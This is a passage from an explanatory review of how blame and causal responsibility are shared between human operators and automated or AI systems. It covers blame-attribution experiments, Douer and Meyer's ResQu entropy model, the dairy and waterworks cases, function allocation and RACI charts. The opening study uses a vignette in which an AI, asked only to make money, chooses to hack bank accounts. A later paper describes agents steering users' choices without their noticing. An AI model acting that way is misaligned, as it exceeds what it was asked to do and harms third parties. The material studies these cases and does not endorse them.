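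*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) provides the best clues to why the findings conflict. Fifty people first read about a user who asked an AI to make money, which the AI did by hacking bank accounts. They rated the AI at 78 out of 100 for blame and the user at 45. New groups then read versions in which the user ordered the hacking, and versions in which the human and the AI swapped places. Each group had about 50 to 90 people.

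| Who gave the instruction | Who hacked the accounts | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, who ordered the hacking | AI | 87 | 47 |
| Human, who only asked for money | AI, which chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI, which ordered the hacking | Human | 87 | 57 |
| AI, which only asked for money | Human, who chose to hack | 94 | 26 |

When the AI chose the crime, people blamed it more than the human who had asked for the money. But they blamed a human who made the same choice even more, at 94 compared with 74 for the AI. Researchers who make only one of these comparisons can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether people blame machines more than humans, even when their findings are consistent.

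The table also gives evidence about perceived autonomy, because Carro and Lagnado varied who had discretion instead of only asking about it. When the AI rather than the user chose the method, blame for the user fell from 87 to 50. This supports the autonomy explanation, but a user who orders a bank hack also intends a crime, which could explain some of the difference. When the AI chose the goal as well as the method, blame hardly changed, which is odd if autonomy is what people care about.

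The blame people assign to the user also depends on how many parties are in the story. Carro and Lagnado told another group that the AI had two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had only asked for money, blame for the user fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing different. Adding the AI's developer to the story also reduced the ratings for the user, while those for the AI stayed about the same. In the loan experiments, participants could divide responsibility only between the human and the partner, not the bank's managers or the software supplier. An inquiry into the waterworks that considered only the operator and the program would probably find more fault with the operator than one that considered everybody involved.

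Avery found that people blamed the driver far more than the company behind the AI, whereas Arnestad and colleagues found that people held the manufacturer more liable than the owner. These results also conflict, probably because the studies differed in who was in control at the moment of harm. Avery's drivers had taken over before the crash, or at least the car had told them to. The owner in Arnestad and colleagues' Norwegian experiment was a passenger in a car that was still driving itself.

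How a scenario describes the error also affects blame. Awad and colleagues found that people were lenient towards the machine only when both drivers had made a mistake. When only one had, people blamed that driver. A scenario that mentions a fault in the automation but gives little detail about the driver is closer to the one-mistake case, which could explain Liu's result, though this is a guess. The setting may also explain some of the variation. Carro and Lagnado note that earlier studies found more blame for automated vehicles than for humans, roughly equal blame in health care, and less blame for a robot than for a human in a farming scenario.

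PsyPost's *Held responsible yet mere tools* reports that people held an AI driving assistant more responsible for good outcomes than for bad ones, while still calling it a tool. Human operators may therefore have to share the credit when a system works well but take most of the blame when it fails.

### Whether clear roles change the blame

No experiment found so far keeps the failure the same and varies only how clearly the roles were stated beforehand. Nyilasy and colleagues recommend that employers make clear who can override an AI and who must approve its output. But this advice is an inference from their results, because they leave the effects of approval rules and visible override powers to future research.

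*Moral reasoning in a digital age* (2024) describes experiments based on a mushroom-picking game in which an AI gives a wrong classification. How much people blamed each party depended on whether they thought that party had an obligation to prevent the mistake and the capacity to do so. Obligation is close to role responsibility, and capacity is close to ability. The researchers measured these beliefs but did not change anyone's role to see whether the blame shifted.

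Avery's bail scenario told every participant that the judge was ultimately responsible and had to review each case, but also that judges rarely departed from the recommendations. Participants leaned towards blaming the judge when the adviser was an AI, but did not put most of the fault on the judge when the adviser was human, even though the judge's responsibility was explicit. Because every participant read the same statement of the judge's role, the experiment cannot show how they would have assigned blame without it.

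How clearly a role is defined may affect blame less than which duties it assigns. A bank could tell a loan officer, "You must approve every decision the AI makes." It could instead say, "You check the applicant's identity documents, and the credit department answers for the AI's assessment." Both instructions are clear. The manual-mode experiments suggest that the first would increase blame for the loan officer, because observers will remember that the officer could have refused. The second might reduce it, because it limits the officer's duties and makes someone else responsible. A good experiment would compare both instructions with a vague one and separately vary whether the officer had the time and information to catch the AI's error.

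### From survey panels to juries and employers

These experiments show people's first impressions when they know little about a case. Real jurors hear days of evidence, arguments from both sides and a judge's instructions, then deliberate together. Avery notes that deliberation might strengthen a bias against operators, since groups sometimes become more extreme, but the research on juries is inconsistent. The effect of a few sentences about handoffs suggests that a good expert witness could matter more than jurors' first impressions. Mock-juror studies of radiologists, and the real jury that divided fault between a driver and Tesla, come closer to what happens in court.

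Awad and colleagues expect jurors to be too lenient with manufacturers when both the driver and the car make mistakes, so they suggest that governments may need to set safety standards for these cars instead of leaving the matter to the courts. They point out that American carmakers had little liability for injuries to occupants until regulation in the 1960s forced them to design cars that protect people in a crash. A gap of less than 3 points in a national sample is weak evidence that juries would get these cases wrong, though there may still be good reasons for such standards.

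The researchers also acknowledge that people may respond differently to real events. They note that the studies that found large differences between hypothetical and real situations were mostly about what people would do themselves, rather than how they judged others. If that is right, ratings of an employee in a story are a better guide to real blame than ratings in which participants imagine being the employee. The finding that people blame themselves more when they work with an AI would then be the least certain result of the loan experiments.

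Employers differ from these participants more than jurors do. A manager who investigates a bad loan has access to records and knows the employee. But the manager may also have chosen the AI and written the approval policy, and would then have a motive to blame the employee that no survey participant had. None of these experiments asked managers to decide on a real warning or dismissal. A bank could test the effect by using its disciplinary files to compare how often it punished employees for similar mistakes made with an AI and with a human colleague.

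## Calculating how much the operator contributed

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, present a way to calculate an operator's contribution without relying on anyone's judgement of blame. Under their model, the operator contributed nothing if an observer who knew everything the machine did could always predict the final action. The harder the action is to predict from that knowledge alone, the more the operator contributed.

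### The ResQu model

Douer and Meyer measure predictability with *entropy*, a quantity from information theory that expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time is easier to predict and has about 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. If an outcome X has possible values x with probabilities p(x), its entropy is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

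They divide a task into collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Y₁ to Yₘ stand for the readings the machine collects, Yₐ for its analysis, Yₛ for the action it selects, and Z for the action that actually happens. The operator's causal responsibility is then:

Resp(Z) = H(Z/Y₁…Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) ÷ H(Z)

The slash inside the brackets means "given". The first term is the uncertainty left about the final action once the observer knows the machine's part, and the second is the total uncertainty about that action. A score of 0 means the machine's part completely determines the action, and a score of 1 means the action is independent of the machine. When a simple alarm gives an operator one of two signals, Y, and the operator makes the choice, X, the formula reduces to H(X/Y) ÷ H(X).

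Suppose an alarm sounds half the time, and the operator is supposed to stop a machine when it sounds and leave it running otherwise.

| What the operator does | Score |
|---|---|
| Always obeys the alarm | 0 |
| Departs from it at random 10% of the time | 0.47 |
| Departs from it only when it is wrong, which is 10% of the time | 0.47 |
| Ignores it and tosses a coin | 1 |
| Always does the opposite | 0 |

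The operator who always obeys the alarm is perfectly predictable once the observer knows whether it sounded. The operator who departs from it at random stops the machine half the time, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit, and 0.47 bits remain once the observer knows whether the alarm sounded. An expert who corrects every error gets the same score as this random operator, and an operator who decides by tossing a coin scores higher than both. The formula also depends on how often the operator departs from the alarm, not on what is at stake. An operator who obeys 999 times in 1,000 and overrides the alarm once, to prevent an explosion, scores about 0.01.

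Douer and Meyer avoided the problem of random disobedience in their calculations by assuming a perfectly rational operator who knows how reliable the machine is and has some information that the machine lacks. They applied the model to a simplified weapon that identifies targets and leaves the decision to fire to a person. The human's score depended most on how well the human and the machine could each tell targets from other objects. It was below 20 per cent when the machine was more than twice as good at this as the human, and close to zero when the machine was more than three times as good. When the two were equally good, the human scored 40 to 60 per cent if both were accurate and 60 to 80 per cent if both were poor, because the human had little reason to rely on a poor machine.

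The score was the same whether the human had to authorise each shot or could only stop it. Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a "human in the loop" does not ensure that the human has any real influence.

### Theory, behaviour and feeling

Real operators are not perfectly rational, so Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the theory with what people did and how responsible they felt. Sixty students played quality inspectors who had to decide from a rectangle's length whether an item was defective. An automated aid showed its own classification as a red or green light. Each student worked with a weaker aid that was right 69 per cent of the time and a stronger one that was right 87 per cent of the time. Half the students were given rectangles they could tell apart about as well as the weaker aid could, and the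 rest were given easier ones, which they could tell apart as well as the stronger aid could.

| Student | Aid | Theoretical score | Measured score | Felt responsibility (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Weaker | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weaker | Stronger | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Stronger | Weaker | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Stronger | Stronger | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The theoretical score is what an ideal inspector would get, and the measured score comes from the students' actual choices. How responsible the students felt followed the same order as the measured scores, so they had a fair idea of how much they were contributing. A statistical analysis suggested that how responsible they felt depended most on how good they thought the aid was.

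The weaker students with the stronger aid contributed almost four times as much as they should have. They overrated their own judgement and, together with the aid, did worse than the aid would have done alone. Their high contribution score therefore partly measured the harm they did by interfering.

In a second experiment, 30 weaker students used two strong aids. One was set to match their priorities, and the other was set to flag defects so readily that only about half its red lights were right. The theory predicted scores of 12 per cent with the first aid and 73 per cent with the second, and the students scored 43 and 85.

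Across both experiments, the average measured scores correlated with the theory's predictions at 0.98. But that figure rests on only six averages, and a correlation can be high even when the predictions are well off. The theory was wrong by more than 30 points in both tests of a weak human with a strong machine that shared the human's priorities, a situation more operators will be in as machines improve.

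### A false alarm at a dairy

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor indicates that a milk tank is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes the tank with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors short-circuits and reports a full tank as empty. If the operator trusts the false reading, the detergent ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. Climbing up to check a tank that really is empty delays production by 15 minutes, which costs 750 shekels.

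Only about one alert in 4,000 is false. The operators estimated that they could judge the state of a tank correctly 90 per cent of the time without the sensor, which is far less reliable than the alerts. Even when an operator believes there is still milk in the tank after an alert, the chance that it is empty is 99.8 per cent. The expected loss is then about 11 shekels for flushing the tank, compared with about 748 for going to look. The best policy is to obey every alert, so the operator's score is 0. The researchers calculated this score from costs and probabilities and did not record what the operators usually did. They draw the same conclusion about any operator whose procedure dictates a fixed response to each signal.

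They then described three incidents to five employees, each from a different job. In the first, the operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator thought a colleague who did this had little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the finance chief and the quality manager all held the operator fully responsible, and the production worker's view was similar. In the third incident, the operator doubted a correct alert and lost 15 minutes checking it. Most of the five thought checking was right, but the supervisor, the finance chief and the production worker still held the operator responsible for the delay.

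Douer and colleagues call these opinions anecdotal and think they reflect a tendency to hold other people more responsible than oneself. But the managers had a point about the first incident. They said the operator should have consulted the shift supervisor, who had filled that tank only half an hour earlier. A full tank normally lasts about four hours, so the supervisor would have had good reason to distrust the alert. The calculation included only two choices, flushing the tank or climbing up to it, and omitted a quick call to the supervisor. It also showed what was best on average, whereas the managers were judging a single incident.

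### Scoring a single accident

An entropy score requires a record of many decisions, or at least known probabilities, but an accident is a single event. In 2011 UBS lost more than $2 billion to unauthorised trading, and an inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on a warning from its own risk systems. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) use this case to ask whether people who disregard a warning should always have to resign when things go badly. They propose two further measures for such cases but do not calculate them for UBS.

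The first measure is the operator's share of the information behind the decision. It compares three estimates of the probability of danger: one from the machine's information alone, one from the operator's own observations, and one that combines them correctly. The share is higher when the combined estimate is closer to the operator's own. The second measure, reasonableness, compares the expected benefit of the operator's choice with that of the best available choice, which scores 1.

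In one example, an alarm puts the probability of danger at 72 per cent, while the operator's own observation puts it at 1 per cent. Combined, the two sources give a probability of 8 per cent. The operator ignores the alarm, and the danger turns out to be real. The operator supplied 79 per cent of the information, but the decision was fully reasonable and the outcome was unlucky. This analysis improves on a single score because it separates how much the operator contributed from whether the decision was bad.

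The reasonableness measure, however, uses an exponential function, so its result depends on the units used for costs and benefits. In the same example, obeying the alarm scores almost 0, but it would score about 0.85 if every payoff were divided by 100. An expert witness would have to justify the scale before a court could rely on the number.

The original model also assumes that people and machines perform consistently over time. *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events* (Saad and Meyer, 2023) drops this assumption and describes a "Responsibility Cliff", in which a change in the operator's ability to detect problems, for example from fatigue, can sharply alter how much the machine influences the decision. An average for a whole night shift could therefore be inaccurate for its last hour.

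### Rival measures

An older approach, which Douer and Meyer call the counterfactual pivotality model, scores a person's responsibility for a known outcome as 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's action made the difference. If five managers vote unanimously to buy a faulty machine, two would have to switch sides before any remaining vote became decisive, so each manager scores 1/3. In the waterworks case, the operator's approval and the other three causes would all score 1, so this measure, like the NESS test, cannot rank them.

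*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) uses an all-or-nothing definition, under which people are responsible if they had a strategy guaranteed to prevent the outcome, whatever anyone else did. The waterworks operator is therefore responsible if refusing the recommendation would have kept the old, safe dose. The same operator scores 0 under ResQu if they approve every recommendation. The two measures give opposite answers because the first concerns what the operator could have done, while ResQu concerns what they added to the machine's decisions.

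*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) offers a graded version of the first idea. Two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. Braking would have given the first car an 80 per cent chance of stopping and the second a 40 per cent chance. If both had braked, the chance of a crash would still have been 12 per cent, so their failure to brake raised the probability of a crash by 0.88. Mu and Najib divide this increase between the cars using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages how much each party adds to the result. The first car's failure to brake raises the chance of a crash from 12 to 60 per cent if the other car brakes, and from 20 to 100 per cent if it does not. The first car's share is the average of these increases, 0.64, and the second car's share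 is 0.24.

This measure assigns more responsibility to whoever was better able to prevent the harm, which fits the principle that responsibility should not exceed ability. It also works for a driver who never brakes, whereas ResQu gives no score to behaviour that never varies, because its formula would divide by zero. But the measure defines ability only as the chance of stopping, so a driver who could not see the other car would get the same share as one who could. Mu and Najib say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility.

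Measures of individual responsibility can also fail when several people cause the same harm. George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, study robots and pedestrians moving on a grid, and count how many possible moves each takes away from the others. If two pedestrians block the same moves, each scores zero individually, because the other would have blocked those moves anyway. Scoring them as a group fixes this. A similar problem arises when two inspectors pass the same cracked valve, since each can say that the other would have let it through.

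To calculate these scores, George and colleagues must specify how everyone was expected to move. In their simulations, everyone is expected to stand still. A different expectation would give different scores, so the measure depends on a judgement about proper conduct, although it is supposed to be only about causes. For an operator, the natural expectation would be to follow the written procedure, which may itself be at fault.

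### What a score leaves out

Two waterworks operators who approve the same dose make the same causal contribution, even if one of them has just read a note saying that the sensor is dirty. They differ in foresight. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) addresses this by adding a condition about an action's moral consequences to the causal condition. The reasonableness measure also helps because it depends on what the operator knew, but it doesn't account for what the operator ought to have found out.

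Leaving out duty is a more serious problem, because operators can lower their score by neglecting their work. The operators at Peach Bottom added nothing to the automation's decisions while they slept, so their score for those hours would be about as low as possible. Yet the regulator fined them because they had a duty to watch.

Comparing the theoretical and measured scores is a partial remedy. If an attentive operator would have scored 60 per cent and the real one scored 0, the operator may have neglected the job. If even an ideal operator would have scored 0, the employer has created an authority-responsibility mismatch, and whoever holds the job is a potential moral crumple zone. An employer can check for this mismatch before anyone starts work, which is the main use Douer and Meyer have in mind. For past events, someone still has to establish what the operator's duties were and whether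 they were fair.

The scores also don't reflect how a person came to have the role. A consultant might accept a large fee to approve decisions, knowing that nobody can check them, while a clerk might suddenly have the same task added to an existing job. Both would score 0 if they approved everything, even though the consultant chose to vouch for a check that did not exist.

ResQu divides the contribution between the operator and the machine, so a low score for the operator does not show who was responsible instead. The machine's share includes every decision its designers, suppliers and buyers made. At the dairy, that would include choosing a sensor that sometimes reports a full tank as empty.

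When people work with AI agents, even who contributed what may be unclear. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) describes research suggesting that AI may have little influence on a project's overall direction but more on small requirements and decisions, and that users do not always notice this influence. For example, an employee might choose from three suppliers shortlisted by an agent and think the choice was entirely their own. The paper argues that tracing such influences cannot settle who is responsible for any resulting harm. A log could show that the agent drew up the shortlist and the employee picked from it, but not whether the employee had a duty to look for other suppliers.

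## Dividing tasks and authority before work begins

*Function allocation* is the decision about which tasks people do and which the machine does. For decades, engineers based it mainly on whether a person or the machine would do each task better, and gave much less attention to who would be responsible for the result.

### From Fitts's list to teamwork

Researchers usually trace the field to *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), a report by Henneman, Frick and colleagues, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. Its eleven short statements comparing people with machines are now known as Fitts's list. According to the list, people were better at detecting faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from particular cases and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly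 and forcefully, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly, calculating and doing many things at once.

Several of the human advantages on the list have shrunk since 1951, most obviously pattern recognition. A deeper weakness is that the list compares people and machines on one ability at a time. At the waterworks, a designer who followed it would have the program calculate the chlorine dose and the operator judge the result, which is the arrangement that made two hundred people ill. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, De Winter and Dodou (2011) argue roughly that people still cite the list after sixty years of criticism because it captures the basic sense of automating anything, since there is little point in giving a machine a job that a person does better.

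Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, treat automation as a matter of degree rather than a choice between person and machine. They split a task into the four stages that Douer and Meyer later used to calculate responsibility, and a designer can automate each stage to a different degree. On their ten-level scale for decisions, the computer gives no help at level 1. At level 5 it acts if the human approves, at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

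The waterworks program is at level 5. The model's main principle is that a level should be chosen for its effects on the person, including their workload, understanding of the situation and skills, because automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it. The scale is a poor guide to responsibility, though, because an operator who cannot judge a recommendation has little influence even at level 5.

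In *Requirements for effective function allocation*, Feigh and Pritchett (2014) distinguish *taskwork*, the work a job needs regardless of who does it, from *teamwork*, the work of coordinating the people and machines who share the job. At a waterworks, dosing the water is taskwork, while telling the night operator that the program has changed the dose is teamwork, needed only because the job is split. Each party must therefore be capable of every function it receives and also of the whole set, including teamwork. An operator might manage any one of twelve duties but not all twelve. Feigh and Pritchett want designers to allocate functions deliberately, before anyone builds the technology and the screens. Changes are expensive after that, and operators are usually told to be careful instead.

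### The monitoring that a task list leaves out

A mismatch between authority and responsibility, where one party performs a function and another answers for it, creates unplanned teamwork especially easily. The party that answers for the function has to find out what the other is doing, monitor it and perhaps step in, and a list of who does what doesn't include this work.

Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015), in *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation*, tried to estimate this hidden work for three aircraft approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Two came from the east, 60 seconds apart, and had to merge with a third from the west. The researchers divided the work into eight blocks, such as controlling speed and managing the route, and assigned each block to either the flight crews or the air traffic controller. They combined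 five ways of assigning the work, ranging from all of it to the controller to all of it to the crews, with the same five ways of assigning responsibility for it. Work and responsibility matched fully in only five of the 25 combinations.

Whenever one party acted and another was responsible, the simulation gave the responsible party a monitoring action. In one combination, the crews controlled their own speed but the controller was responsible for it. The controller's workload peaked between 350 and 480 seconds into the run. The controller also had to monitor heavily at three moments, the last of which began at 480 seconds. A plan that counted only assigned tasks would have left out this monitoring and shown the controller's workload about to drop.

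Across the combinations, giving tasks to the crews shortened the controller's task list. But the total demand on each party, including monitoring, depended more on what that party was responsible for than on what it had to do. The tasks themselves required the most information exchange when the work was split about equally, because each side kept needing values that the other had set.

The simulation estimates how much monitoring a design would require, and when, while designers can still change it. It cannot prove that mismatches create a need for monitoring, because the researchers built that rule into it. Its pilots and controller also never made mistakes or hesitated, and they checked every relevant action instantly. A busy human controller would skip some checks, so in practice a mismatch may require monitoring that nobody does.

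Ijtsma and colleagues credit the idea of the mismatch to the psychologist David Woods. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods imagined a type of computer consultant that is now very common. The user supplies the data, the machine offers a solution, and the user accepts or overrides it. The user has full authority on paper, but Woods asks whether the user has it in practice when the only realistic options are to accept or reject the solution.

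He calls the result a responsibility/authority double bind. Some users will reject every recommendation, perhaps by finding reasons to think the machine unreliable. Others will never override it, because the consequences for them of a mistaken override would be too serious. The second reaction makes sense for someone who expects an inquiry. An operator who refuses a good recommendation has made a personal error against expert advice, while one who accepts a bad recommendation was at least following the program, although that may not count for much afterwards, as the waterworks operator discovered.

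Woods contrasts giving a problem to a machine with referring it to a human specialist. People generally hand over both authority and responsibility to the specialist, but they hand over only the problem-solving to the machine. Asking users to work out their own answer first and then compare it with the machine's doesn't remove the double bind, and it also means doing the job twice.

His alternative is for the machine to supply evidence that helps the person decide. The dosing program could report that the chlorine reading had risen by a third overnight although the flow and the dose were unchanged. An operator who saw that might well suspect a faulty sensor. This is less convenient than a recommended dose with a button beside it, and it would waste effort on decisions that the machine makes far better than any person. It is probably more honest to let the machine make those decisions and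 hold someone other than the operator responsible for them.

### Interdependence analysis and RACI charts

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) gives designers a way to find these problems on paper for teams of people and robots. Johnson and colleagues object that dividing up tasks, taken literally, ignores coordination, when the hard part of joint work is usually that one party's action depends on another's. Dependence is *hard* when the job cannot be done without it, as when a robot needs help to lift a heavy load. It is *soft* when help is optional but useful, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues suspect that handling soft dependence well separates great teams from good ones.

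Their *interdependence analysis* is a table. The designer breaks the job into tasks and lists the knowledge, skills and abilities each one requires. The next columns set out a possible team, in which one party performs the task and the others help. Further columns swap these roles, so the designer can compare a robot helped by a person with a person helped by a robot. The designer also gives each cell a colour.

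| Colour | The performer | A supporting team member |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the task | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with perfect reliability | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity needed, but not enough | Can supply what the performer lacks |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

The combination of colours matters more than either colour alone. A yellow performer is a machine that sometimes errs. If its supporter is also yellow, a person can catch some of the errors, but if the supporter is red, the person can't catch any. The waterworks had a yellow performer and a red supporter, although the supplier's contract treated the operator as a safeguard.

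Johnson and colleagues ask for three properties in each relationship the designer decides to support. *Observability* means that each party can see the relevant parts of the other's state, *predictability* means that each can rely on what the other will do, and *directability* means that each can influence the other. Too much information can be as harmful as too little. Meeting one need can also create another. For example, a guide dog helps a blind person navigate, but the person then has to control where the dog goes.

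The team behind the method used it in a 2013 virtual robotics competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and finished first of 26 teams. The result is encouraging, but it does not show how much the method contributed, because the teams also differed in software and skill, among many other things.

The method does little to establish accountability. Johnson and colleagues recognise that permissions and chains of authority also tie team members together, but the colours record only each party's capabilities, so a designer could fill in the whole table without asking who would answer for a failure. The colours also describe capacity only at the time of the analysis. If Bainbridge is right about fading skills, a supporter rated yellow at launch may be red two years later, and the table would not show the change unless someone redid it.

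Offices more often use a *RACI chart*, which gives each task up to four kinds of participant. The *responsible* party does the work, and the *accountable* party, normally only one person, answers for it. Others are *consulted* before a decision or *informed* after it. This sense of "responsible" is narrower than the one used in law or ethics, and the difference regularly causes confusion.

The chart readily exposes tasks with no owner or with two, but it works less well when someone enters an AI system as the responsible party. A machine cannot answer for the result, so every such row contains a mismatch between authority and responsibility. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* that this mismatch makes it unclear how a team should share responsibility. Between two people, it is ordinary delegation. A manager can ask a subordinate how the work is going,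 and a subordinate who cannot do the work can say so. A machine will report its progress or signal that it cannot do a task only if somebody built it to, and the chart has no column to record whether it has these functions.

It also has no column for who monitors the work, who may override it, or how much time they would have. A person whom a machine "informs" might get one clear warning or, like the operators at Three Mile Island, more than a hundred alarms. Sommerville's responsibility models share some of this weakness. To keep the picture simple when duties are being assigned, they deliberately leave out what each duty requires its holder to do. That is reasonable for a first pass, but the models then don't show whether anyone can carry out the duty.

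### A responsibility table for the waterworks

A more useful table would combine the strengths of both methods, with columns for capacity and accountability. With a few invented details, the table for chlorine dosing at the waterworks on the night of the accident would look like this.

| Part of the job | Who performs it | Who monitors it | Who may override it | Information and time | Who answers for the result |
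|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the chlorine | One sensor | Nobody | Nobody | No second sensor and no cleaning record | Nobody named |
| Set the dose | Program | Operator | Operator | The recommended dose, and about two minutes to approve it | Operator |
| Check the water leaving the plant | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | No alarm | Nobody named |

The mismatch is in the middle row, where the program performs the task and the operator answers for it. Such a mismatch is tolerable if the accountable person can monitor the work and step in. This operator had only one number and two minutes, which wasn't enough to do that, so the entries under "monitors" and "may override" are only formal.

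The other two rows make this worse, because the operator who approves a recommendation also becomes accountable for any sensor fault behind it, and no later step would catch the error.

The cheapest fix is to give the operator a kit for testing the water by hand. But if the program makes a recommendation every half hour and each test takes 15 minutes, including the walk to the tank, the 16 tests in an eight-hour shift would take four hours, on top of the operator's other work. The operator could do any one test but not all of them. Feigh and Pritchett's requirement about the whole set of functions is meant to catch this problem. Within a month the operator would probably be skipping tests, in violation of the waterworks' signed procedure.

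Another quick fix is to change only the last column, so that the supplier or a manager answers for the dose. This would be fairer to the operator, but the townspeople would still fall ill, so a better version also changes the work.

| Part of the job | Who performs it | Who monitors it | Who may override it | Information and time | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the chlorine | Two sensors, which a technician cleans weekly | Program, by comparing them | Operator, who can take a sensor out of use | Both readings and the date of the last cleaning | Maintenance manager |
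| Set the dose within fixed limits while the sensors agree | Program | Separate alarm on the water leaving the plant | Operator, who can restore the last safe dose | The alarm sounds an hour before the water reaches any home | Process manager, who sets the limits |
| Set the dose in all other cases | Operator, after a hand test | Engineer on call | Engineer on call | The test result, while the program holds the last safe dose for up to an hour | Operator for the test, process manager for the procedure |

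On the night of the accident, the dirty sensor's reading would have differed from the clean one's. The program would have kept the old dose and called the operator, who would have done one hand test instead of 16. The operator is now responsible for a task that takes 15 minutes and has a clear result.

The repaired table still has a mismatch, because the program sets the routine doses but the process manager is responsible for them. But responsibility has moved to someone with the authority and means to act on it. The process manager chose the limits, can change them during office hours with months of records available, and can switch the program off if the limits prove wrong.

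The new arrangement still has weaknesses. Both sensors could get dirty at the same time, so the alarm on the outgoing water should work on a different principle. The last safe dose may stop being safe if heavy rain changes the river water, so the program can hold it only for a limited time. As with the guide dog, the repair has also created new dependencies. Somebody has to test the alarm, and the engineer on call has to be awake and able to see the readings. If the sensors disagree six times a night, the operator is overloaded again, so the waterworks would need to count how often each row of the table applies and redo the table when those counts change.

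### Evidence that clear roles help

The evidence for such tables is indirect, because we have no experiment comparing waterworks that use them with waterworks that don't. Most of it comes from ordinary workplaces, where psychologists have asked employees how clear their roles are and compared the answers with how well they perform. Tubre and Collins (2000) pooled many such studies in a meta-analysis, *Jackson and Schuler (1985) Revisited*, and found a correlation of about −0.21 between role ambiguity and job performance after correcting for measurement error. The correlation for role conflict, meaning incompatible demands, was only −0.07.

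A correlation of −0.21 means that role ambiguity accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in performance. That is modest but not trivial, given that a manager can clarify a role with a conversation. The direction of cause is also uncertain. Unclear roles may make people perform badly, but people who are struggling may also find their jobs more confusing, and managers may explain less to employees they have given up on. Everyone in these studies worked mainly with other people, so the findings may not apply to human-machine teams.

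In an experiment closer to human-machine teams, 24 people each spent four 30-minute sessions defending a simulated base with several unmanned vehicles, working with either a human teammate or an autonomous one. In some sessions, the participant supervised and directed the teammate's work. In others, the participant and the teammate each had a role with its own tasks. Teams with separate roles did better on every measure of performance, and the participants had a lower workload.

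The result fits the idea that dividing work in advance reduces the effort spent on teamwork, since a supervisor who must assign each task has to do so on top of other work. But both arrangements made clear who was in charge, so the experiment did not compare clear roles with vague ones. It also did not examine blame. Performance did not differ between human and autonomous teammates, although people communicated more with the human ones and rated them as more trustworthy and reliable. With only 24 participants divided between the two kinds of teammate, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in performance.

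Newer work on AI teammates suggests that teams may benefit from flexible roles as well as clear ones. In their review, Lou and colleagues treat *role specification*, the assignment of well-defined roles, and *role fluidity*, the ability to exchange them, as complements. Specification gives a team structure, and fluidity lets it adapt. Their framework is mostly a research agenda and doesn't specify how much of each a particular team needs. In another experiment, 28 military personnel completed ten missions, some with a support system that prompted them to switch tasks and allowed flexible allocation. They performed better relative to their workload with the system, but the benefit varied by role and by team. Since the system provided the prompts and the flexibility together, either could have produced the gain.

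None of this shows that a responsibility table prevents accidents. The main argument for using one is that a missing sensor check is easier to find in a table than in an inquiry, and checking the table takes little effort.

### When events do not fit the plan

A serious objection to fixed roles is that accidents often begin with something nobody planned for. The Three Mile Island operators had a clear rule against letting the cooling system fill completely, and following it helped destroy the reactor. A team whose members keep to their assigned tasks may do worse in an emergency than one whose members do whatever needs doing.

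Engineers have responded with *dynamic* or *adaptive* function allocation, in which the division of work changes while the system runs. The program might take over more tasks when the operator is busy and return them later. Johnson and colleagues, who worked on such systems for years, say the main difficulty is deciding what to change and when, especially since designers struggle to predict how one change will affect the rest of the team. A poorly timed switch can also make roles ambiguous just when the team most needs them to be clear.

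A compromise is to let roles change, but only by rules that everyone knows in advance. In an early example, the engineer Terrence Fong built a robot that could ask its human partner whether the objects ahead were rocks, or whether it could drive through. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself. The rule covers what triggers the request, how long the robot waits and what happens if the human doesn't answer. That may be enough on an empty test site, but where the robot could hurt someone, the rule would also have to specify who is responsible for what it decides without an answer. It would be hard to justify giving that responsibility to the human for failing to reply within four seconds.

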